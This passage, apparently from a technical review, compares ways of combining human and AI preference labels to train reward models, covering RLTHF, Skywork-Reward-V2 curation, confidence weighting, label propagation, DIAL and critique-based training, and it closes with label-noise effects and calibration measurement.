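To test placement, the team started with about 33,000 Arena labels and added between a quarter and all of the 6,796 trusted STEM pairs. They used the trusted pairs only for training, only for guiding the weights, or split them, with 250 pairs guiding the weights and the rest used for training. The split gave the lowest loss on the 6,796 held-out test pairs for every amount of trusted data, even though it left slightly fewer trusted pairs for training than the training-only option.

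So using 250 pairs as a guide set helped more than adding them to the training data. At the largest budget, those pairs made up less than 4% of the trusted labels. But this experiment used no AI labels, and the right number of guide pairs could be different when a judge's systematic bias is the main problem.

Developers can also use trusted pairs to select a subset of the training data, but this can skew the data. TracIn, an older method, scores each training example by its estimated effect on the target loss, and the developer keeps the examples with the best scores. When the team kept only the top 10% of the Arena pairs, the shorter response was preferred in 81% of them, compared with 40% of the full collection. The STEM test loss rose to 1.74, compared with 0.64 when the team kept 90%. The team didn't establish that length caused the failure, but a reward model could easily learn from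 such a subset that shorter responses are better.

### Small label errors can survive fine-tuning

Another way to use trusted labels is to train on the large, imperfect dataset first and then fine-tune on the trusted one. Driss and colleagues prove that this can leave a bias, however small the individual label errors are.

Their theorem concerns linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The correct label depends only on the first feature. In the large dataset, half the labels are correct. The other half are too high by δ when the second feature is positive and too low by δ when it is negative. The data also has many weak features that are unrelated to the correct label.

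Because the errors follow the second feature, a model trained on the whole dataset, however large, gives that feature a weight of about 0.4δ when it should be zero. Fine-tuning then uses n trusted examples, fewer than the number of features. The model can fit all of them perfectly through tiny adjustments to the weights on the weak features, which requires little change to the wrong weight.

If v is the combined variance of the weak features, the squared error that remains after fine-tuning is at least

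(v / (v + n))² × δ² / 2π

With δ = 0.5, v = 100 and n = 10, the bias causes a squared error of 0.040 before fine-tuning and at least 0.033 after it.

Using the same trusted examples to choose training data works much better in this setting. Suppose an ideal procedure tries every subset of a fixed size, smaller than half the dataset, and keeps the one whose trained model does best on the trusted examples. That model's error goes to zero as the dataset grows, even with only four trusted examples. Four are enough because, in the limit the proof considers, the model's error depends on just two weights. Its expected error is then at most 12 times that of a model trained on a subset with only correct labels, whose error goes to zero.

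The theorem holds only if there is a large group of correctly labelled examples. If a judge prefers long answers on every topic, there may be no such group. Weights can't be negative, so the method can ignore a wrong label but can't reverse it. Subtracting the judge's measured error, as the prediction-powered loss does, still works even with such a judge. The proof also assumes a perfect search over subsets, which the method only approximates. It further assumes that fine-tuning runs until the model fits every trusted example. Stopping early or adding more trusted labels would change the result.

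### Other mixtures gave different results

In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. The AI labels came from Google's PaLM 2 L, which compared new summaries sampled from a model already trained on human feedback and from its starting model. People preferred the resulting language model to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained with human labels alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. After an adjustment for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. Lee and colleagues don't report how many AI labels they used, so the human share of the mixture is unknown.

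Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) directly varied the share of human labels in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to compare two responses and explain its choice. The human labels came from HelpSteer2. The other labels were constructed as in Nemotron-Cascade, with an answer to a slightly altered prompt serving as the worse response.

| Human share of the mixing weights | Accuracy on RewardBench |
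|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5% |
| 17% | 85.8% |
| 33% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 84.2% |
| 67% | 85.8% |
| 83% | 84.7% |
| 100% | 85.6% |

The best and worst mixtures differ by only 2.5 points in accuracy, with no clear trend across ratios. A 17% human share tied for best while a 33% share was worst, which looks more like noise than an effect of the ratio.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, fixed the budget instead of the number of labels. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair, including the cost of generating the conversation, at one or two cents. They split $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% on human data. Even so, human-labelled pairs made up only 13% to 44% of the helpfulness mixtures and 22% to 60% of the summary mixtures.

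Banerjee and colleagues trained three language models with DPO. Training on a mixture nearly always gave worse results than training on the better single source, and sometimes worse than training on either. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B won 52% to 56% of comparisons against reference summaries when trained on mixtures, 59% when trained on human data alone, and up to 72% when trained on synthetic data alone. The team suggests that developers commit to one source. That advice conflicts with the Arena result, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

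| Study | Judge's agreement with people | Prompts and responses from the two sources | Who judged the test | Result of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driss and colleagues | 68% | Same collection | Arena users | Worse than human labels alone without weights, better with them |
| Pham and colleagues (images) | 83% and 93% | Same collection | Mainly a scorer trained on people's choices | Pooling slightly worse than human labels alone in one case, slightly better in three |
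| Lee and colleagues | 78% | Summaries of similar posts | People | No gain over human labels alone |
| Wang and colleagues | Not applicable (constructed labels) | Different prompts and responses | Benchmark with known better answers | No clear trend |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Not measured for the labelling judge | Different prompts and responses | AI judge | Usually worse than the better single source |

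### Why the results differ

The quality of the judge matters, but its rate of agreement with people is only a rough guide to how well a model trained on its labels will do. Lee and colleagues also used a much smaller judge, PaLM 2 XS, which agreed with people on 63% of summary pairs, compared with 78% for the large judge. People preferred the language model trained with the small judge's labels to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the one trained with the large judge's labels. The difference between those two rates wasn't quite statistically significant.

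The small judge's mistakes were probably fairly harmless. When the team swapped the order of two summaries, the judge chose the same position 56% of the time. Averaging the two orders turns many of these choices into soft labels near 50%, which have little effect on training. The reward model trained on these labels reached 66% accuracy on held-out human labels, slightly above the judge's own agreement rate, although the team had measured the judge on easier pairs. The Arena study used hard labels from Gemini, so each mistake counted as much as a correct label until the method learned to give it less weight.

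The prompts and responses can matter more than the labels. In the Arena study, humans and AI both labelled random samples from one collection, so changing the mixture mainly changed who did the labelling. Wang and colleagues combined reasoning prompts from one dataset with general prompts from another. Their ratio therefore also controlled how much reasoning data the model was trained on.

The problem is greater in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment. Before using DPO, they trained each language model to imitate the preferred responses in its dataset. The human-labelled summaries came from a dataset published in 2020, while a much newer language model wrote the synthetic ones. One starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B, won 41% of summary comparisons before this training. That fell to 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs and rose to 52% with 10,000. A model may learn less from good labels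 on poor responses than from mediocre labels on good responses.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) showed how large this effect can be in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many developers at the time first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage raised win rates by more than ten points for most of the models tested. But imitating GPT-4's answers without using preference labels worked as well or better, and adding GPT-4's labels after that brought little or no further gain.

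The team illustrated the reason with a small simulation. The weaker model's own responses ranked around the 40th percentile and the stronger model's around the 80th. Preference labels could teach the weaker model to choose among its own responses, but few of those were as good as the stronger model's responses, which it could have imitated instead. The study included no human labels, so it can't show the effect of mixing them with AI labels, but it shows that a gain after adding AI labels may come mostly from making up for weak starting data.

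The measured gain also depends on the source of the test labels. After five rounds of training on constructed labels, Wang and colleagues' model improved from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, where people supply the labels, its agreement with those labels rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. The gain on HelpSteer2's human labels was larger, from 65.5% to 71.0%, but less than half the gain on RewardBench. A mixing experiment scored only on RewardBench could miss much of what human labels contribute.

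*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) used AI labels in its general-purpose experiment, although it presents its method as a combination of human and AI feedback. A language model writes out its reasoning about two responses, and the preference recorded in the dataset, UltraFeedback, determines which reasoning the model should learn from. The model therefore learns to reproduce another model's preferences. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, it was about as accurate as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, at around 74%, and it did better on unfamiliar material. The experiment didn't vary the ratio of human to AI labels.

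Human test labels have a drawback too, because they tend to favour reward models trained on labels from the same group of people. In Lee and colleagues' study, reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. Yet people liked the resulting language models equally well on the first two tasks. On the third, they rated 88% of responses harmless when the language model came from AI labels, compared with 76% when it came from human labels.

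The same study contains an even clearer mismatch between reward model accuracy and people's preferences. A reward model trained on labels from a short judging prompt was 77.9% accurate on human test labels, while one trained on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning was 74.2% accurate. When the team used each to train a separate language model with reinforcement learning, people preferred the summaries from the one trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time.

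## Experiments on where the human labels are placed

In most of these experiments, people labelled whichever pairs happened to be in the sample. A developer can instead choose which pairs people label and how to use their labels. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic chose the pairs by subject. Driss and colleagues gained more from 250 trusted pairs by using them to learn weights than by training on them. Several newer methods select individual pairs for people to label, or use human labels to check the reward model, train a labeller or explain a choice.

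### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the AI labels most likely to be wrong. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method works as follows:

1. An AI judge, usually GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. For each training pair, the developer takes the score of the response the AI preferred, subtracts the score of the other response, and sorts the pairs by this gap.
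4. The developer reverses the AI's label on the pairs with the most negative gaps, without asking anyone.
5. People label the next pairs up the list.
6. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels with the larger gaps. The cycle then returns to step 3.

A negative gap means that an AI label conflicts with what the reward model learned from the other labels. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers medical answers that express uncertainty, but picks an overconfident one on a particular pair. The reward model has learned the general pattern, so it gives the overconfident answer a lower score and the gap is negative. This fails if the reward model has memorised its training labels, because every gap is then positive and no pairs are flagged.

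The cut-off for reversing labels comes from the shape of the sorted list of gaps. They fall steeply at first, level off, then fall steeply again at the end. If the first bend is at a gap of +3, the method reverses every label with a gap below −3, and people start labelling at −3 and work upwards.

The team tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of 161,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and on TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. They then used the last reward model to label the whole dataset.

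| Accuracy on held-out pairs | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model after people had labelled 6% (HH-RLHF) or 7% (TL;DR) of the full dataset | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| New reward model trained on the whole relabelled dataset | 91.8% | 89.6% |

The human effort comes to about 9,700 labels for HH-RLHF and 6,500 for TL;DR.

Xu and colleagues found that, at 6% human labels, accuracy rose 15.9 times as much per human label with RLTHF as with random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. So random labels added only about one point on HH-RLHF and less than two on TL;DR. A gain of about this size is expected, because if GPT-4o is wrong on a quarter of the pairs, checking a random 6% of them corrects only 1.5% of the labels.

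The team also trained language models with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their responses with those of the starting model. On HH-RLHF, the model trained with RLTHF won 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for randomly placed human labels and 55.7% for human labels on every pair. On TL;DR, the win rates were 62.3%, 59.8% and 60.2%, in the same order. RLTHF's lead of about two points over full human labelling is close to the margin of error for 4,000 test prompts, but its lead over random placement on HH-RLHF is well beyond it.

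### How much of the gain comes from aiming

RLTHF differs from the random baseline in which pairs people label, but it also repeats the human labels and leaves out AI labels near the doubtful end of the list. The team used the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge to test how much these last two steps matter.

| Reward model accuracy | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before any human labels | 75.0% | 74.7% |
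| After five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| After five rounds with targeted human labels, but no repetition or exclusion | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| After five rounds of full RLTHF | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition and exclusion, targeted labels gained about a point, roughly what random labels gained in the main experiment. So targeting the labels isn't enough if they remain a small minority among uncorrected AI labels. The paper doesn't test random human labels with the same repetition and exclusion, which would isolate the value of targeting.

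The 6% figure also understates how much the reward model depends on people. All the human labels are in one quarter of the dataset, so after six rounds people had labelled 24% of the pairs the reward model was training on. Each human label was repeated four times, so the human labels carried at least 56% of the training weight. A reward model trained on those 9,700 human labels alone would be a useful comparison, and it might do quite well.

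The "human" labels are also unusual, because Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and then reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. Each "human" label therefore records which response that reward model scores higher. The team did this because both datasets contain many mistaken labels, and DPO gave better results with the changed labels than with the originals. But another reward model can learn these consistent labels much more easily than the choices of real annotators.

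Using real annotators would probably hurt RLTHF more than it would hurt random labelling. RLTHF sends people the pairs that are hard for the reward model, and many of these will be close calls, on which people are least consistent. The team acknowledges that human mistakes in the original data are mixed in with the hard pairs that RLTHF selects. Repeating each label four times would then also repeat the mistakes.

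By the fourth round, labelling in rounds had raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with having people label the same number of pairs all at once. Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, so the team recommends about two. The choice of judge made little difference once people had labelled 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o mini began 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR, but by then the gap was under half a point on both.

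### Errors the reward model won't flag

RLTHF finds AI labels that are inconsistent with the other AI labels. If the judge makes a mistake consistently, the reward model learns the mistake and predicts it with high confidence.

Suppose GPT-4o picks the longer answer to nearly every cooking question, although most people prefer the shorter one. The reward model learns to score long cooking answers higher, so the pairs where GPT-4o chose the long answer have large positive gaps. RLTHF treats their labels as reliable and trains on them again in the next round. The few pairs where GPT-4o chose the short answer have strongly negative gaps. RLTHF reverses those correct labels without a human check, which makes the bias stronger than it was in the original AI labels.

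The method includes one safeguard, in which people check a sample of the confident pairs before the first round. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 pairs on HH-RLHF. The check is meant to catch a judge that has badly misunderstood the task. If a bias had corrupted 5% of the confident labels, the sample would contain about eight corrupted labels, which would be hard to tell apart from ordinary disagreement.

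A developer could reserve part of the human budget for a random sample of the confident pairs in every round. This would also let the developer correct the judge's bias by subtraction. The doubly robust loss used for that correction requires every pair to have some chance of a human label, and most confident pairs in RLTHF have none.

GPT-4o's errors in these experiments were real, so the rise to about 90% accuracy shows that many of a judge's mistakes are inconsistent enough to find. We can't tell from the overall accuracy whether the remaining errors, about 10%, are scattered or concentrated on a few kinds of pair.

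### Using human labels to check the reward model and guide the AI judge

Testing the reward model against people's judgments reveals a bias it shares with the judge. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the data collection for *Skywork-Reward-V2* around such tests. The team, at Skywork AI, started with 40 million public preference pairs whose existing labels came from many sources and varied in quality.

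Human labels are used here mainly to measure the reward model's errors and to give the AI judges worked examples. The reward model is trained mostly on AI labels. The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million labelled pairs, counting both human and AI labels. Each round has three steps.

First, the team trains a reward model on the AI labels and keeps the version that is most accurate on the human ones.

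Second, the team looks for new pairs that resemble the ones the reward model gets wrong. For each human-labelled pair, let p be the probability the reward model gives to the response people preferred. The number of similar pairs to retrieve is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

If the reward model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, the team retrieves three similar pairs (8 × 0.3 = 2.4, rounded up). At 0.95 it retrieves one, and at 0.51 it retrieves four. If the model ranks the wrong answer higher, the team always retrieves eight, however small the margin.

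Third, several language models label the retrieved pairs. The prompt for each pair includes similar pairs that people have already labelled. Each model answers more than once, and the team combines the answers within each model and then across models.

If the reward model scores long cooking answers too highly, it will rank some human-labelled cooking pairs incorrectly, and the next round will collect more cooking pairs. The judges will also see examples in which people chose the shorter answer. RLTHF has no equivalent step. The method still depends on which pairs people labelled, because it can't detect a bias on a topic with no human labels. Its search for similar pairs compares the conversations and the descriptions of what a good answer needs, but not the candidate responses, so it should be better at finding pairs on the same topic than pairs with the same contrast in length or style.

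The second stage extends the process to tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. If the choice of the best reward model from the first stage matches a pair's existing label, the pair stays in the dataset. If not, the AI judges decide, again using human-labelled examples. The team also trained a separate reward model only on the human-verified labels. As another filter, the team kept pairs whose existing labels matched both this model's choice and the choice of either the AI judges or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labels.

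The first of these rules has a weakness similar to RLTHF's. If a biased label matches a biased reward model, the pair stays in and no judge looks at it. The reward model trained only on human-verified labels gives some protection, because it didn't learn from the AI judges.

The final training set has 26 million pairs, so the first-stage human labels make up less than 4% of it even if all of them are included.

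### Human labels against AI labels in the Skywork data

Liu and colleagues tested the main components on the first round. They filtered the same random sample of public pairs in different ways, then trained a reward model on the remaining pairs plus the starting data. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting reward model. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the AI judges' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI labelling without them.

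People's advantage depended heavily on how they worked. In a second test, the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and instructions for judging that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

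The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the gain from unaided human labels is within the noise. It is also barely larger than the gain from AI judges alone. Annotators following the full protocol had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. The team calls this human annotation, but it is a person's judgement supported by AI. Several of the benchmarks test whether an answer is correct, which is where these tools should help most, so the gain might be smaller on matters of taste.

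These tests measure how useful human labels are for filtering training data. They don't compare validation with other uses of the same labels, so they don't show whether the labels would have been more useful in the training set.

Checking the labels mattered more than collecting more of them. In an earlier 16-million-pair version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on an apparently random 1.8% of the checked mixture, about 290,000 pairs, outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the labels on discarded pairs and adding them back also improved results at every stage, which means many of those labels must have been wrong in a consistent way.

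### Training a small labeller and trusting it when it is confident

People can also label a random sample that serves only to train an AI labeller. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used 30% of the human labels in each dataset to train a labeller with at most half a billion parameters. This model then labelled the other 70% of pairs, and the researchers used only those AI labels to train a larger language model with DPO.

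The method, called confidence-weighted preference optimisation, gives each AI label the weight

C = 2 × (P − 0.5)

where P is the probability the labeller gives to its preferred response. A labeller that is 73% sure gives the pair a weight of 0.46, and one that is 55% sure gives it a weight of 0.10.

At the start of training, this weighting is identical to using soft labels. A hard label's initial pull of 0.5, multiplied by a weight of 0.46, is 0.23, the same as that of a soft label of 0.73. Later, a soft label stops pulling once the implied probability reaches 0.73, while a weighted hard label keeps pulling the responses apart, though ever more weakly. Part of the benefit may therefore be the same one Anthropic found when it replaced hard labels with soft ones.

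Afzali and colleagues compared this with DPO on all the human labels. They measured how often a separate reward model rated the trained model's response above its starting model's. Averaged over four datasets, the new method raised this score from 66.4% to 68.8% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 65.1% to 70.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. On the combined HH-RLHF data, however, the smaller model scored two points lower than with full human labels. With 20% of the human labels, about 34,000, the weighted method scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for all of them.

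Each result comes from a single training run, so the 0.6-point lead means little. The models also differed before DPO, because each had been trained to imitate the preferred responses in its own training data, and those responses depended on who supplied the labels. The percentages therefore don't share a fixed baseline. A reward model scored the responses, so the results don't show that people would prefer them.

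The labeller agreed with people on only 63% to 69% of pairs in the Anthropic data. Keeping only its most confident 30% of labels often worked better than keeping all of them, and weighting labels by confidence worked better still. RLTHF directs human effort to the uncertain pairs, whereas confidence weighting largely ignores them. Ignoring them may be sensible when the two responses are about equally good, since a wrong label then does little harm. But both methods rely on confident AI labels, and biased labels get the most weight when the labeller is confident in them. Placing the human labels at random at least allows some of them to be held back to check for such a bias.

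### Stretching 500 labels

Sometimes a developer has only a few hundred labels from the people whose preferences matter, such as speakers of a particular language or members of a small community. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) uses 500 labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The probe then labels 50,000 more pairs for preference training.

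On HH-RLHF, the probe matched the original labels 57% to 62% of the time. When asked directly, the language models matched them close to 50% of the time, even with a 14-billion-parameter model. The activations evidently contain some information about preferences that the models don't use when they answer.

The team compared the result with DPO on the same 500 labels alone. An AI judge preferred the version trained with the probe's labels for four of the five language models, though the advantage was negligible for one of the four. For the largest model, the version trained with the probe's labels won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. The smallest model did slightly worse with the probe.

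The team then gave the direct method more labels. With 1,000, the probe version still won more often than it lost for four of the five models, but with 2,500 it lost more often for all five. Label propagation thus multiplied the value of the 500 labels by somewhere between two and five, which is useful but far less than the hundredfold increase in the number of labels. Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for random errors gives a similar result. At 60% agreement, 40% of the labels are reversed, and 50,000 such labels are worth about 2,000 original ones.

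The evaluation relied mostly on an AI judge, which is a weakness because the method is aimed at groups whose preferences AI judges may not share. A small test with four human annotators gave the same general pattern. Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from many countries. In one model, the activations for preferred and rejected answers were clearly separated before the developer's preference training and much less separated afterwards. If this is common, a commercial chatbot could be a worse source of labels for these groups than the untuned model it came from.

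### Letting human labels decide how far to trust the judges

A few human comparisons can also determine how much weight a large set of AI judgements should get. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this to rank chatbots. It doesn't train a reward model, so it gives each chatbot one overall score rather than scoring individual responses.

The method first estimates how much each AI judge favours the response shown first, and removes that effect. It then finds the pattern of scores the judges share. In the simplest version, the human scores are a multiple of this pattern, so the human comparisons only have to determine one number, rather than the 19 needed to estimate 20 chatbots' scores from human comparisons alone.

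With n human comparisons, the human-only estimate has an expected excess loss of about 19/(2n). The anchored estimate has an expected excess loss of about 1/(2n) if the judges' shared pattern is right. If the pattern is wrong, the anchored estimate has an additional error D that doesn't shrink as n grows. Anchoring is better when D is below 9/n, which is 0.0225 with 400 human comparisons and 0.00225 with 4,000. As with pooling, the more human labels a developer has, the more accurate the AI judges need to be.

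DIAL's adaptive version avoids a fixed choice by minimising

human loss + λ × AI loss

It selects λ by estimating how well each candidate value would predict a human comparison left out of the fit. It therefore uses the same human comparisons for training and validation.

In simulations with ten items, four well-behaved judges and at most 200 human comparisons, anchoring raised the rank correlation with the true human order from 0.75 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The adaptive version did almost as well. When the judges' errors depended on which pair they were comparing, the anchored version did worse than human labels alone unless there were more than 6,400 AI comparisons. The adaptive version did better than both throughout.

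Cai and colleagues combined up to 3,200 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) with about 210,000 comparisons from 21 AI judges. With fewer than 800 human comparisons, the human-only method sometimes had no finite solution, for example because one chatbot had won every comparison. DIAL still produced rankings that agreed well with held-out human votes. When the team cut the AI comparisons to 2,000, adding human comparisons improved the adaptive version but hardly improved the anchored one.

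Using many judges doesn't remove a bias they all share, because the bias becomes part of their common pattern. Multiplying that pattern by one number can't correct the bias, so the adaptive version has to move towards the human data. This problem is harder for reward models, because a single λ would apply to every topic even if the judges were reliable on only some.

### Collecting explanations as well as choices

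Besides choosing between two responses, annotators can write critiques explaining what is good or bad about them. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such critiques to train generative reward models, which also write critiques. All 60,000 training pairs had preference labels, and 12,000 of them (20%) also had human critiques from HelpSteer3.

The critiques address a weakness of training on choices. With only two options, a model that reasons badly will still choose correctly about half the time, and ordinary training rewards it for doing so. EnGRICH also rewards the reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max turns each human critique into a list of key points, and a second model learns to write such lists for pairs without a human critique. A third model checks which points the reward model's critique covers. If m points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique's score is

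q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With two matches, one missing point and one error, q is 4/7, or 0.57. The training reward is zero for a wrong choice and 1 + λq for a right one, so good reasoning can't make up for a wrong choice. If every attempt at a pair fails, the reward model can revise a critique once using the list of points, without being given the answer. Only the reward model is needed after training.

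The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Labels only | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% |

The labels were the same in both columns, so the gain of about three points came from adding human critiques. It also depended on extending the critiques to other pairs. When Li and colleagues used the key points only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the Gemma model averaged 67.4%, no better than with labels alone. They also kept all 60,000 labels and increased the number of critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, and performance rose at each step.

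Some of the benefit may come from Qwen3.7-Max, which extracted the key points and marked the critiques used to train the checking model. The smaller models trained without human critiques didn't get this help from Qwen3.7-Max either. Having an AI model write critiques for the same 12,000 pairs would separate the effect of the human critiques from the effect of Qwen3.7-Max. People also take longer to write a critique than to make a choice, so a fair cost comparison would compare 12,000 critiques with a larger number of plain labels.

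### Six placements side by side

The gains in the table can't be ranked because each study uses its own baseline and measure. Only RLTHF was tested against random placement of the same number of human labels.

| Source | Where the human labels go | What they do | Number | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Pairs where the reward model doubts the AI label | Replace AI labels in training, with four times the weight | About 9,700 (HH-RLHF) or 6,500 (TL;DR) | Accuracy up from 74.7% to 89.6% and from 78.8% to 88.0%; random placement added about one point and under two |
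| Liu and colleagues | A varied set of public pairs | Validate the reward model, locate its errors and serve as examples for AI judges | Part of a first stage of about 1 million pairs | Filtering by people added 2.3 points and by AI 0.1; examples for the judges added 0.9 |
| Afzali and colleagues | A random 20% to 30% of pairs | Train a small labeller | About 34,000 at 20% of HH-RLHF | With 30%, 2.4 and 5.5 points above DPO on all human labels, as scored by a reward model |
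| Galatolo and Beloucif | A small sample from the target group | Train a probe that labels 50,000 pairs | 500 | Worth roughly 1,000 to 2,500 labels used directly, for most models |
| Cai and colleagues | Comparisons between chatbots | Set the scale and weight of the AI judges' shared ranking | Up to 200 in the simulation quoted | Rank correlation up from 0.75 to 0.98 |
| Li and colleagues | 20% of pairs, as written critiques | Teach the reward model what its reasoning should cover | 12,000 critiques | 3.3 and 2.9 points above training on the same labels without critiques |

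## Calibration and inherited bias in trained reward models

Studies of label placement mostly measure success by accuracy or win rates. But a reward model's scores can become much less informative with little change in its accuracy, and two equally accurate models can differ widely in how often they wrongly prefer a longer or better-formatted answer. Tests on fixed responses can reveal both problems before anyone uses the scores to train a language model.

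### Swapping labels deliberately

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs. Wu trained one reward model with 86 million parameters and another with 2 billion at each rate, then tested them on 8,552 held-out pairs with the original labels.

The small model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of the labels swapped, falling by 0.9 points at a 10% swap rate, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information about preferences, it fell to chance. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, the gap halved at a swap rate of 16% for the small model and 33% for the larger one.

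Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because random errors mostly shrink score gaps without reversing them. Under the formula for random errors, the halving point would be 25% or lower with enough data. The larger model's halving point was higher, at 33%, which suggests that its scores didn't exactly match the probabilities in its labels after a single pass through the data.

Individual choices also changed more than accuracy did. At a 10% swap rate, the small model disagreed with the model trained on unswapped labels on about 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Retraining would probably cause some of these changes even without swaps.

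Which labels Wu swapped also mattered. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is surprising, because reversing a clear preference should do more damage than reversing a close one. If the result holds up, it is a problem for both human and AI labels, since people and AI judges probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

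Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong before the swaps, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. That seems low, because if all the disagreement were random error and both groups erred equally often, the error rate would be about 24%.

Large labelling errors can go unnoticed in practice too. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the AI-labelled dataset behind several of the experiments on mixing and correction. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Statistical tests detected even the 10% swaps in Wu's experiment, but they compared the affected models with models trained on unswapped labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

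### Why noisy labels can produce a length bias

Wu reports that the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 in the unswapped condition, 0.22 at swap rates of 10% and 20%, 0.29 at 30%, and 0.39 at 50%. From the 50% result, Wu concludes that a model trained on pure noise orders responses by length.

The rise from 0.16 to 0.39 compares two different measures. The 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, while the other figures are Pearson correlations, which also depend on the size of the scores. The Pearson correlation at 50% was 0.15, about the same as without swaps. A Spearman correlation of 0.39 still shows a clear tendency to score longer responses higher, but it is far from a strict ordering by length.

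The labels can't explain that tendency, because at 50% they are unrelated to length. A likely source is the pretrained network. A reward model calculates its score from the network's internal summary of the text, and length probably accounts for much of the difference between two summaries. Training on random labels changes the score in an arbitrary way that will often correlate somewhat with length. But this should favour short responses as often as long ones, so a consistent lean towards long ones would need some further cause. Wu doesn't test these explanations.

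At lower swap rates, label noise makes subtler features harder to learn, which may lead a reward model to rely on length. Length is visible in every pair, while a subtle factual mistake may appear in only a few. An AI judge with no length bias could therefore still produce a length-biased reward model if its labels were noisy enough. Researchers have to rule this out before they attribute the reward model's bias to the judge.

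### Measuring calibration

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single reward score can't be calibrated because only the gap between two scores corresponds to a probability.

To check calibration, a developer converts the score gap in each held-out pair to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, sorts the pairs into bins by that probability, and compares the predictions in each bin with people's choices. The table shows results for a hypothetical reward model tested on 1,000 pairs.

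| Average implied probability for the higher-scoring response | Pairs | How often people chose it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 300 | 53% | 2 points |
| 65% | 250 | 58% | 7 points |
| 75% | 200 | 63% | 12 points |
| 85% | 150 | 70% | 15 points |
| 95% | 100 | 81% | 14 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

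ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed rate − implied probability|

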